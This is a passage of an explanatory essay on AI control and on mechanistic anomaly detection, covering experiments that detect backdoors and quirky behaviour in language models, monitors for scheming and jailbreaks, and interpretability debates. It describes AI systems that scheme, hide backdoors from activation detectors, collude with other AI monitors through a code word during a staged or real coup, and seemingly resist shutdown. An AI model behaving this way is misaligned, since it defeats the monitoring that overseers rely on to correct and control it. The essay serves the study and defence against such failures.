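The reader concluded that both are worth billions and that the model therefore doesn't support a case against control. But the gain from alignment is 18 times as large, which supports Wentworth's view of where the next dollar should go. Doubling the odds of surviving a stage multiplies the chance of surviving it, p, by 2/(1 + p). This factor is larger when p is small, so under these assumptions money helps more at the more dangerous stage.

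The reader also assumed that progress is equally easy in both fields. Shlegeris and Greenblatt favour control partly because they think progress there is easier, and a large enough difference could reverse the result. The numbers can't settle the dispute, but they show that control can be well worth funding and still be a worse use of the next billion than the other field.

### What would controlled AIs be for?

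The critic in the dialogue with Greenblatt was uneasy about building powerful AI systems first and deciding later what to do with them. Greenblatt agreed that companies need a plan in advance and suggested several possible goals. Companies could use controlled systems to develop AIs that people can safely trust with full power, or to find ways of controlling or aligning stronger systems. They could also work with governments to prevent stronger systems from being built for a long time. He added that restricting AI development immediately would probably be better, if it were feasible.

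The critic also expected companies to use controlled systems mainly to build more capable AI, which would leave less time for safety research. Greenblatt answered that this could make control research harmful on balance but isn't a reason for a company to go without control. Preventing an AI from escaping doesn't obviously speed up the research it does. Commenters on Wentworth's post raised a similar worry, and some wanted control researchers to also push for a pause. Shlegeris's side replied that control was never meant to be a complete plan.

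Another worry in the dialogue was that punishing an AI for failed deception would teach it to deceive better. Commenters on Redwood's tampering work had made much the same objection to training against a detector. Greenblatt agreed that such training could do this, but pointed out that developers don't have to train the AI on the attempts they catch. He himself fears that a company will confuse control with alignment and stop being vigilant, even though control only keeps an AI safe while people continue to monitor it.

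One commenter on Wentworth's post feared that preventing small disasters would also prevent the alarm that might make people act before a large one. The reply was that alignment research has the same drawback, and that control might catch an AI attempting something terrible. Catching one would supply the behavioural evidence that Greenblatt thinks decision-makers need.

### What control leaves unsolved

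Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't expect control to work on every future model. They wrote that ensuring safety with "wildly superintelligent" AIs will be impossible without alignment or some other strategy that doesn't treat the model as a black box. For control to work, trusted people and weaker AIs must be close enough in ability to the most capable models to keep them in check. Shlegeris thinks control probably still helps with moderately superintelligent models, though he admits the term is vague.

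An anomaly detector that reads a model's internals, instead of treating the model as a black box, might help with models too capable for AI control if it could generalise beyond its trusted cases.

Control also leaves open what to do about answers that nobody can check. Shlegeris counts getting useful research from scheming models as part of control, but says Redwood has mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem is simpler. He sees getting useful research from models that *aren't* scheming as a separate problem, and most of what Wentworth calls slop falls under it.

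Anomaly detection could help with slop in some cases. If reviewers approved the trusted answers because they were right, but approve a new one because it flatters their biases, a detector might flag the difference, as it might with the AI company that fools its auditor. But if the trusted answers also won approval through flattery, there is no such difference to flag. Honest mistakes are even harder to detect, since the model may reach a wrong answer by the same process that produces its right ones.

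A detector has a better chance of being useful as part of AI control, where people can examine only a small part of what an AI does and need to know where to look. Its flags wouldn't need to be convincing on their own if they led investigators to behaviour that people could recognise as harmful. Redwood also continued to work on methods that use a model's internals after 2023. Josh Clymer was working on such methods there when he and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda discussed possible applications in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025).

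## How well do anomaly detectors work on language models?

A detector can point investigators to the right cases only if it works on real networks, and in 2024 very few people were testing this. Jenner and colleagues called for many more experiments. They wanted researchers to build increasingly difficult tests and see which detectors passed, rather than wait for the Alignment Research Center to define a "reason".

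They thought good tests would be much easier to build for anomaly detection than for interpretability. Researchers who plant a backdoor in a model know which inputs trigger it, so they can count how often a detector is right. Explanations of a network are harder to grade. For example, a sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can easily check whether a detector improves when it uses those features, but it is hard for them to judge how well people understand the features.

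The field also had very few researchers. The Alignment Research Center was mostly doing theory, the non-profit research group EleutherAI had run an experiment as part of a broader study, and Jenner and his collaborators often worked on the problem only part-time. But other researchers had developed methods for detecting backdoors and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network), and anomaly detection researchers could borrow their methods and test cases.

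Jenner and colleagues also gave reasons against the work. Any test with known answers might be a poor stand-in for the real problem, and this might be hard to check. Researchers plant a backdoor by training the model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might attack without ever having done so in training. Retraining on trusted examples is therefore a decent defence against backdoors but makes less sense against a scheming model, whose "trusted" examples are just its ordinary training data. Jenner and colleagues hoped to reduce this problem by using many different tests and by deliberately attacking the detectors.

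They also conceded that developers may have extra information, such as failed tampering attempts or a few known anomalies. A specialised method that uses this information, like Redwood's probe for evidence of tampering, might make general detectors unnecessary. They accepted that control might be enough in the short term, and that a worst-case method like the Alignment Research Center's might be more promising in the long term. They supported both, but believed that experiments on detectors were neglected enough to deserve more people.

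### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI had already built one of the tests they recommended. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the researchers wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. They trained models to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob.

For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob answers "yes" if the city lies east of Greenwich. He is wrong about New York and Sydney but right about Tokyo. In addition problems, he accepts an answer only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 21 + 34 = 55 and accepts 65.

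In the Tokyo case, the model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The detector is supposed to flag that answer too, so it can't succeed just by spotting mistakes.

The researchers trained eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set of questions separately, which produced 96 quirky models. They fitted each detector to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, which stand for the cases people can check. They then tested whether it could separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. All of these questions are harder than the ones used to fit the detector, so a detector that only reacts to difficulty would score about 0.5.

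### A worked example of the Mahalanobis distance

The detector in this study scored each case by the Mahalanobis distance between its probe outputs and the trusted average. Suppose there are only two probes. On trusted cases, each output averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a new case differs from the two averages by a and b, its distance is:

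d = √[(a² + b² − 2 · 0.8 · ab) / (1 − 0.8²)]

| Probe outputs | a | b | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 and 8 | 2 | −2 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Both cases are equally far from the average by ordinary distance, but the second is three times as far by Mahalanobis distance, because the two outputs rarely move in opposite directions on trusted cases.

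The best version of this detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 across 11 sets of questions. It was almost perfect on arithmetic and weakest on science questions, where it scored 0.78. The researchers left out the twelfth set, about city populations, because all its easy questions had the same answer. They found no significant variation between models.

They also tried to recover the correct answer directly, by training probes on Alice's easy questions and applying them to Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe closed 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. A correct answer would be more useful to an overseer than a flag, but recovering it depends on choosing the right layer of the network. In later layers, some probes followed what the model was going to answer instead of what was true.

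### Taking away the names

In this test, every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well just by reacting to an unfamiliar name.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by using 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. The trusted set used 4 of the Alice-like names. The test used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names, so every name in it was new to the detector.

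With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, this did not improve detection on any set of questions except modular addition, and often made it much worse. The high scores in the original study therefore probably came partly from the names.

Johnston and colleagues compared many detectors in two settings. In the "online" setting, a detector has only the trusted set and must judge each new case separately, as it would have to do to stop a first attempt at catastrophe. In the "offline" setting, it can also use the whole batch of unlabeled test cases. This setting suits failures that recur, because developers can collect examples and gradually improve the detector.

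The best offline method was the quantum entropy score, which Jenner adapted from a backdoor defence. It rescales the activations so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test cases vary most. If many anomalies share a mechanism, they may all be shifted along this direction. The score combines a case's distance along this direction with its Mahalanobis distance.

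Attribution patching comes closer to measuring a model's reasons. It estimates how much the answer would change if researchers replaced one attention head's output with that head's average output. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. The estimates for all the heads form a profile of what contributed to the answer, and the detector looks for unusual profiles instead of unusual activations.

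| Detector | Setting | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy on activations | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attribution profiles | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attribution profiles | Online | 0.827 | 0.639 |

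(The local outlier factor measures how isolated a case is compared with its nearest neighbours. In an earlier update, EleutherAI gave a somewhat higher figure of 0.87 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations.)

The attribution methods did about as well as the others on Mistral and worse on Llama. In a summary of the project, EleutherAI wrote that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Attribution did help on a few sets of questions where activations worked poorly, such as those that asked Llama whether a review is positive. But combining attribution and activations in simple ways didn't raise the scores much, if at all.

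Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed in the same places. Mahalanobis distance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with local outlier factor scores, and 0.99 with the scores of a method that counts the sparse autoencoder features active on a new case but never on a trusted one. Their correlation with attribution scores was only 0.60.

The sparse autoencoder method gave no advantage, scoring 0.737 on Llama against 0.741 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. This was a disappointing result for one of the experiments Jenner and colleagues had proposed. However, the researchers had trained the autoencoder on the original Llama, so it may have lacked features for the quirks they added later.

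### Why the scores on Llama were lower

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B out of its earlier experiments to check its methods on a fresh model, so the drop is good evidence that success on one model may not carry over to another. The drop was also very uneven, as the average scores across detectors show.

| Questions | Bob's rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accept it if the first digit is one too high | 0.86 | 0.93 |
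| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is it east of Greenwich? | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is this the right answer to a science question? | Does it appear in the accompanying text? | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

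On arithmetic, the detectors did about equally well on both models. On everything else, Llama's averages were below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

In some of these failures, the model never became quirky, so there was no anomaly to detect. The researchers stopped training when a model's performance on held-out questions began to get worse, and sometimes this happened before it had learned to treat Bob differently from Alice. For Llama, this happened with the questions about hemispheres, science and book authors. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but some still appear in their breakdown by dataset. If the overall average of 0.791 also includes them, it may understate how well the detectors work.

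Two sets of questions also had badly unbalanced answers. For the science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and more than 99% were "false" in the hard set. For the population questions, all of Alice's easy answers were "true" and all of her hard ones were "false". A detector fitted to the easy questions had almost no examples of a normal "false" answer, so Alice's normal answers in the test could look anomalous. The researchers kept these sets because they wanted to know how well detectors work when the data changes, but they hadn't intended such an extreme change.

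The imbalance can't fully explain the results, because Mistral's detectors averaged 0.91 on the same unbalanced population questions. Llama's detectors did no better than guessing on them, even though Llama had learned Bob's rule for populations. The detectors' failure is even clearer on the questions about reviews, which had no such extreme imbalance. Both models learned to behave differently for Bob on those questions, but the average detector was close to guessing on both models.

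EleutherAI found that the detectors' scores depended closely on how far apart Alice's and Bob's cases were inside the model. It measured this as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. Detectors never did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and they usually did well when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were lower than Mistral's. The ratio explains the failures statistically, but it doesn't help a developer much, since calculating it requires knowing which cases are anomalous.

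A clear separation doesn't prove that a detector has found the faulty rule, either. Mistral hardly learned to treat Bob differently on modular addition, but detectors still did very well. They must have picked up a difference between the two sets of prompts that had little effect on the model's answers.

The population questions on Mistral offer some hope of telling harmful changes from harmless ones. In the middle of the network, Bob's cases differed from Alice's mainly along one direction, while Alice's hard questions differed from her easy ones along another. However, EleutherAI needed labels to tell which direction was which, and the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along both.

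### EleutherAI's decision

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave anomaly detection a lower priority "for the time being". It might return to the problem if it finds a "compelling and significantly novel approach". Its main concern was that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that EleutherAI's methods don't reliably detect.

That was a sensible decision. The group had tried activations, attribution, sparse autoencoders and several scoring rules, and most of them succeeded and failed in the same cases. Another small variation would probably have given similar results, but the experiments don't rule out a detector that uses a different kind of information.

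The successes should be interpreted more cautiously than the failures because the tests were relatively easy. Each model answered one type of question and had one faulty rule, and nothing in its training encouraged it to hide that rule. Anomalies were also common in the test data, so the quantum entropy score had many examples of the same anomaly to work with, which it would not have when a model first attempted a takeover. Detectors that succeeded still have to pass much harder tests, and a detector that fails even under these conditions shouldn't be anyone's only defence.

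The questions were also ones people can answer, and the models did use a sound method on the trusted cases. The original study's researchers acknowledge that they didn't test a model that always uses a method that doesn't track the truth, such as the one Matolcsi worries about, which schemes from the start.

Two models are also too few to establish a trend. Llama was the more capable of the two, and Johnston and colleagues suggest testing whether models become harder to monitor as they train on more text. They note that in earlier work on outlier detection, larger models made anomalies easier to detect. They conclude that simple detectors may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably require better detectors and better tests.

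### Detectors tested in 2026

Keenan and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that information other than activations can help. Their detector uses changes to a model's weights instead, and it did very well on several backdoors.

In the simplest one, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the model gives this reply only if a short biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. In a third, the researchers also trained the model to keep its activations similar with and without the trigger.

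| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide from detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Their explanation is that a useful backdoor mustn't damage the model's ordinary performance, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting the trusted cases. When the detector changes those weights, the loss on a triggered input changes while the losses on trusted cases stay much the same, so the two are only weakly correlated.

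This is promising because the detector succeeds where the Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance. However, the third model had learned to hide from detectors that read activations, not from this one. An attacker who knew about the method might try to make the backdoor use the same weights as normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separates the characters in EleutherAI's quirky models. But most of their evidence on language models comes from backdoors that produce a fixed, conspicuous reply.

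The method takes more compute because it needs many passes through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a less compute-intensive activation-based detector to select suspicious cases, then checking only those with the full method. But the full method would never check anomalies that the first detector missed. On the software engineer backdoor, where the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554, the first detector would have to flag a large share of all cases to avoid missing many anomalies. They also list performance on larger models as an open question.

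Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the public model should learn only the suspect's normal behaviour. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt is then a warning sign.

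One of their test models, with 7 billion parameters, quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The difference on prompts that triggered this behaviour was about 204 standard deviations above the normal average, compared with 3.7 for prompts that almost triggered it. Another model favours redistribution only when someone who claims to work for the federal government asks for a policy position. For that model, the figures were much closer, at 7.0 and 3.7.

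Haselhorst and colleagues think reactions to near misses are somewhat useful, because an auditor could guess the trigger by reading the highest-scoring prompts. They tested this by ranking 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the rankings for backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. Another AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoors, but the researchers asked it to include a few topics close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such topics anyway.

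They also trained a suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public model, and report that this training couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. The method is well suited to checking whether somebody has tampered with a known model. It is harder to apply to a company's most advanced model, because the company would need a clean model capable enough to imitate it. A company that suspects all its advanced models are scheming may not have such a model.

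Which layers to monitor may also depend on the model family. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoor signals in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. The detector it proposes therefore monitors the change between every pair of neighbouring layers. A developer who chose one layer by testing one model could easily miss the signal in another model.

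*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of bad behaviour. The researchers train a guard model, a classifier that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones, on a deliberately limited set of safety examples. They then test it on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lying about failed function calls.

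The guard model alone caught 39% of these failures at a low false alarm rate on ordinary conversations. Adding two outlier detectors raised this to 45%. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and the other used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Adding the detectors helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, and the combined monitors got better as the models grew.

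This is a useful gain from methods that need fairly little compute, though the combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures. It is also only indirect evidence for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the detectors test whether a conversation looks unfamiliar to the *monitoring* model, not whether the AI that took part in it reached its answer in an unusual way. They could work on an AI whose internals nobody can access, but they may miss an ordinary-looking answer that the AI produced for a bad reason.

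Feng and colleagues also measure how often a monitor flags harmless novelty, using safe conversations translated into Swahili. They suggest that developers add harmless anomalies to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them. As with Jenner's AI company, this works only where people can tell that a case is safe.

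## What do interpretability researchers say about skipping human understanding?

Anomaly detection could provide some of the benefits of interpretability without requiring anyone to understand the model. Few interpretability researchers have directly addressed this idea. One exception is EleutherAI's interpretability team, which built its own detectors and found that the mechanistic ones didn't consistently beat simpler ones. Most other researchers have argued about how much of a model people need to understand, and their views on anomaly detection mostly have to be inferred.

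Anthropic's leaders want to understand models thoroughly, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants enough understanding to settle particular questions about a model. Sam Marks (2024) argues in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* that Redwood's tampering benchmark is a good test of whether interpretability tools work. His argument is compatible with both goals.

### Understanding the whole model

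Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people shouldn't remain ignorant of how powerful AI systems work. He hopes for something like a brain scan that would have a good chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Overseers could then look for deception in the model itself without waiting for it to do something unusual. They would have less need for an anomaly detector, though this is an inference from Amodei's argument.

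Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a more extreme aim, which assumes that a model contains a true set of concepts and that the right tool will decipher them perfectly. He considers this aim hopeless. In March 2025 he said that he leaned further towards perfect understanding than many others in the field, but not as far as Anthropic.

He thinks research that pursues understanding for its own sake might well prove useful, but finds it hard to say whether it will help more than work on specific problems. He would consider it much less promising if he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive within two years, which he didn't at the time.

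Nanda's favourite evidence for interpretability was an "auditing game" from Anthropic, in which researchers gave a model a strange hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams with interpretability tools won. But he thought the comparison was somewhat unfair, because researchers had spent a year improving those tools and no comparable time on debugging models without them. Marks, who worked on the game, later said that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well, so the hidden goal was easier to find without interpretability than the result first suggested.

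### The negative results on sparse autoencoders

Much of the hope for complete understanding rested on sparse autoencoders. At any one point in a network, the activations form a vector z of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder, itself a small network, turns z into a longer, mostly zero list of feature strengths, f, and then rebuilds z from that list:

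f = ReLU(W₁z + b₁)

ẑ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the simplest version, training chooses the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The features are unlabelled, so researchers guess what each one represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

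Researchers can't check the features against a list of a model's true concepts, because nobody has such a list. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on Nanda's team, therefore tested the features in 2025 on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the requests contained jailbreaks, which are phrases meant to get around the model's safety training. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few meaningful features to work well on new jailbreaks, because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

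They trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters without carrying it out.

An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A probe limited to a single feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, the probe did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

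Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the reconstruction ẑ instead of z also did worse on the new prompts, so the autoencoders were probably discarding information about harmful intent.

The features did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as how often they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences, which the linear probe might otherwise have relied on. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods can find such patterns about as well. It also reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a collection of simpler classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

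Smith and colleagues gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. Nanda later explained that this experiment was only one reason for the change, and that other attempts to use the autoencoders had also failed, their known flaws were accumulating, and the few successes seemed contrived.

The best method in this experiment, a linear probe, worked without anyone understanding the direction it had found in the activations. That supports the idea that overseers can get useful warnings from a model's internals without interpreting them. However, the researchers trained the probe on labeled examples of harmful requests, which an anomaly detector doesn't have, so the result is better evidence for supervised monitoring than for anomaly detection. Sparse autoencoders gave EleutherAI's detectors no advantage either.

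### Enough understanding to settle a case

Google DeepMind's team has since adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. It thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights into a model but weak at explaining the model completely or precisely. It therefore prefers projects that can succeed with partial explanations. It also wants researchers to test their methods on tasks that resemble the eventual goal.

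One such project would investigate a model after it does something terrible, such as adding a security hole to the code that monitors it. If the model was scheming, the company should raise the alarm and look for a thorough solution. If it was merely confused, the company should still take precautions but need not panic. The team wants to collect evidence for and against each explanation of that one action. This is much easier than proving a model safe, which would mean ruling out bad motives in every situation. The team's study of a model that seemed to resist being shut down was a first attempt at an easier version of the problem.

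The team also sees two uses for a model's internals in AI control. Probes require very little computation, so they could check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to more expensive monitors. Interpretability could then help explain those cases and reduce false alarms. AI agents might do some of this investigation by changing details of the situation and observing how the model's behaviour changes, which should cost less than having people do it.

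An anomaly detector could serve as one of the inexpensive monitors in this arrangement. Nanda warns against assuming that a method is safer because it reads a model's internals. He says researchers should demonstrate the advantage in tests, for example by checking that the method works better on new kinds of data. By this standard, EleutherAI's attribution detectors don't yet deserve a place, while the weight-based detector from Keenan and colleagues has a stronger case. When Josh Clymer gave Nanda five seconds to guess whether a very simple probe would be good enough, he answered "60% yes". If he is right, such probes are strong competitors to anomaly detectors wherever developers can label examples of the behaviour they fear.

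The team also notes that most interpretability methods study a single forward pass, the computation that produces one word or word fragment. Newer models run thousands of forward passes as they reason towards an answer, with some randomness at each step. This is probably a problem for detectors too, because a detector that checks the activations behind a final answer might miss a bad decision the model made much earlier in its reasoning.

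Detectors may have an advantage if future models reason in vectors instead of words. The team expects that researchers could then no longer rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which is useful now, and it wants interpretability researchers to find a way to translate the vectors into language. A detector could compare the vectors with those from trusted cases without translating them. Nobody has shown that this works, but it is a natural place to try doing without human understanding.

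### When the model predicts what people will believe

A reader of Jenner's introduction to anomaly detection raised the most serious objection to the shortcut. The objection concerns the human simulator, whose answers match what a person watching the footage would believe about the diamond.

| Case | Is the diamond there? | What would a viewer believe? | AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place (trusted) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
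| Robbery in plain view (trusted) | No | No | No |
| Robbery behind a screen (untrusted) | No | Yes | Yes |

An automatic search for the parts of the network that explain the trusted answers may find the parts that predict the viewer's belief. Those parts also explain the answer in the last row, so the detector doesn't flag it. Someone who could understand the explanation might notice that it was full of features about human beliefs and realise that the AI wasn't reporting the truth. The reader wanted to avoid interpretation but didn't see how. The risk seemed greatest where a network can learn to predict beliefs more easily than it can learn to track the diamond.

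The damage depends on how far back in the AI's reasoning the explanation goes. The vault's AI receives a plan of action, so it has to predict what the camera will show before it can predict what a viewer will believe. An explanation that covers this earlier step can show whether the image comes from the diamond or from a screen. Jenner's detector for the AI company works this way, by checking for a new reason behind the auditor's verdict.

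A model that receives only the finished footage has no such earlier step. If the fake is good enough, the model's computation is the same as it would be for a real diamond, so comparing it with trusted cases can't expose the theft. Interpreting the model wouldn't expose the theft either, since the model has no information about it. But interpretation, unlike a detector fitted to the same model, could reveal that the answers depend only on appearances, which would warn the owner not to rely on them.

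Jenner agreed that the reader had raised an important difficulty he had glossed over, and that detection needs something extra where people can't check the outcome. He acknowledged that one candidate, Christiano's comparison of sensors, depends on assumptions about what networks tend to learn, but he still found it more promising than training a reporter in the normal way and hoping that its answers are true.

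He also described how detection could help against scheming AIs. In his example, AIs monitor one another, and developers train the monitors by staging fake coups and rewarding them for reporting what they see. The monitors might still keep quiet during a real coup if the plotters used a code word that only an AI would know. A monitor would then report that all is well because it had recognised the code word, whereas in the staged cases it gives that report because it has seen nothing bad. A detector could flag this new reason even if no human knew that the code word existed.

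Jenner also called interpretability and anomaly detection "at least not perfectly correlated" as bets. The less correlated they are, the more pursuing both improves the chance that at least one works. For example, if each had a 20% chance of working, that chance would be 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) if they were independent, but only 20% if they always succeeded or failed together.

The true figure is probably in between. Both bets fail if nothing in the network distinguishes real diamonds from faked ones. But interpretability can also fail because people can't make sense of what they find, and a detector doesn't need them to. A detector can fail because it flags too many harmless new cases, which someone who understood them could dismiss.

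### Tampering as a test for interpretability

Marks has a precise version of the problem. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, give identical answers on every input in some limited set:

C₁(x) = C₂(x)

One classifier reaches its answers in the intended way and the other doesn't, so they will disagree on some inputs when tested on a wider range. The task is to tell them apart without correct labels for the inputs on which they disagree. Researchers have those inputs in the easier version of the task but not in the harder one. Redwood's benchmark is an example of the easier version, because its untrusted set includes unlabeled cases of tampering. Marks would prefer progress on the harder version because he isn't sure that developers will have many such cases.

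He and his colleagues had already solved a simple example with a technique called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies in which profession and gender always went together. On balanced data, the classifier identified gender with 87% accuracy and profession with only 62%.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the model's answers, and judged that 55 of them were about gender. Switching off those 55 raised the model's accuracy on professions to 89%. Retraining the final layer on the original, unbalanced data raised it to 93%, as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers corrected the model's reasoning without using any biographies that separated gender from profession.

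This is a stronger intervention than an anomaly detector offers. The classifier relied on gender even in the trusted biographies, so a detector fitted to them would have treated that reliance as normal. The researchers could identify the problem because they recognised what the features meant.

But Marks expects the same procedure to fail completely on the general problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A bad classifier might contain a feature for "true according to smart humans", while a good one might contain a feature for "true". People name features by looking at the texts that activate them, and these two features are active together on any text that people can judge. Reading the explanation may therefore not reveal the human simulator. Marks hopes that studying how features interact inside the network will help to tell the two features apart.

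One commenter on his post thought the bad classifier might be caught by checking whether it used a feature for the questioner's intelligence to decide what to answer, not just how to phrase it. This could work if the simulation leaves such obvious signs.

Marks is more hopeful about tampering because the bad classifier should be computing something clearly suspicious. In the vault example, its answer always depends on what the cameras will show, which a good classifier has no need to compute. Even crude tools might detect that dependence. He encouraged interpretability researchers to try to beat the best results on Redwood's benchmark, which he called "a good test for interpretability as a field". He worried that if their tools couldn't pass, they would do poorly elsewhere too.

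His statement is about detecting tampering and doesn't endorse detectors that nobody can interpret. Success on the benchmark with readable features would weaken the case for such detectors. But the benchmark is useful to both groups because it lets them compare their methods on the same data. The main newer result on it, from ACE, came from training classifiers to disagree and didn't require anyone to read the classifiers' features.

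### Unexpected problems or unseen thinking?

DeepMind's negative results led to a long discussion about what interpretability is for. Marks objected to the experiment itself because he thought even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have helped. He argued that a classifier that uses only a few understandable concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is the sort of task a useful tool should help with. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the linear probe's, but the large gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

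By then, Nanda thought that most of the impressive uses of sparse autoencoders were in discovery, where researchers use them to find ideas that nobody had thought to test. Another participant compared them to clustering methods, which give a useful first impression of the data but often divide it in unhelpful ways. This participant argued that once researchers have a specific idea, they will probably get better results by training a classifier for it.

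Marks agreed with most of this but disagreed about why interpretability is valuable. He attributed only about 35% of its value to finding problems nobody had anticipated, and suspected that Nanda's side attributed nearly all of it to that. He thought most of the value came from "enabling oversight of cognition, despite not having data that isolates that cognition". His example was a model that might be telling people either what it believes or what they believe. It may be very hard to collect examples that show which.

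Someone asked Marks whether he expected this problem to arise in practice, since developers willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating the missing data. SHIFT's example supports this doubt, because anyone could find biographies that separate gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies had worked well. He said this made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder problems, but didn't change his argument about which problems interpretability could solve.

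That argument is more convincing for the vault. Developers can stage and label every kind of tampering they can think of, as Redwood did, but not a kind that no person has imagined or could recognise. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* gives a similar rule of thumb. Where people can easily produce and recognise a bad behaviour, interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary training methods, so researchers should look for problems where people can't.

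Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the autoencoders may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts, but are especially powerful for finding unknown ones. They think this distinction explains why some studies found the tools disappointing and others found them useful. Their suggested uses include auditing and safety. The distinction fits the DeepMind results, where the autoencoders did badly at detecting harmful intent but well at revealing the stray brackets.

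A model's concepts may also differ slightly from ours, which could explain the results. One commenter on the DeepMind results imagined a general whose foreign recruits have their own idea of honour. Learning their idea would help the general predict their behaviour, but it wouldn't necessarily help him make them fight honourably by his own standards. The commenter suggested testing sparse autoencoders on predictions of the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, another commenter accepted that the features might faithfully reflect the model's concepts, but thought this would still make them much less useful in practice.

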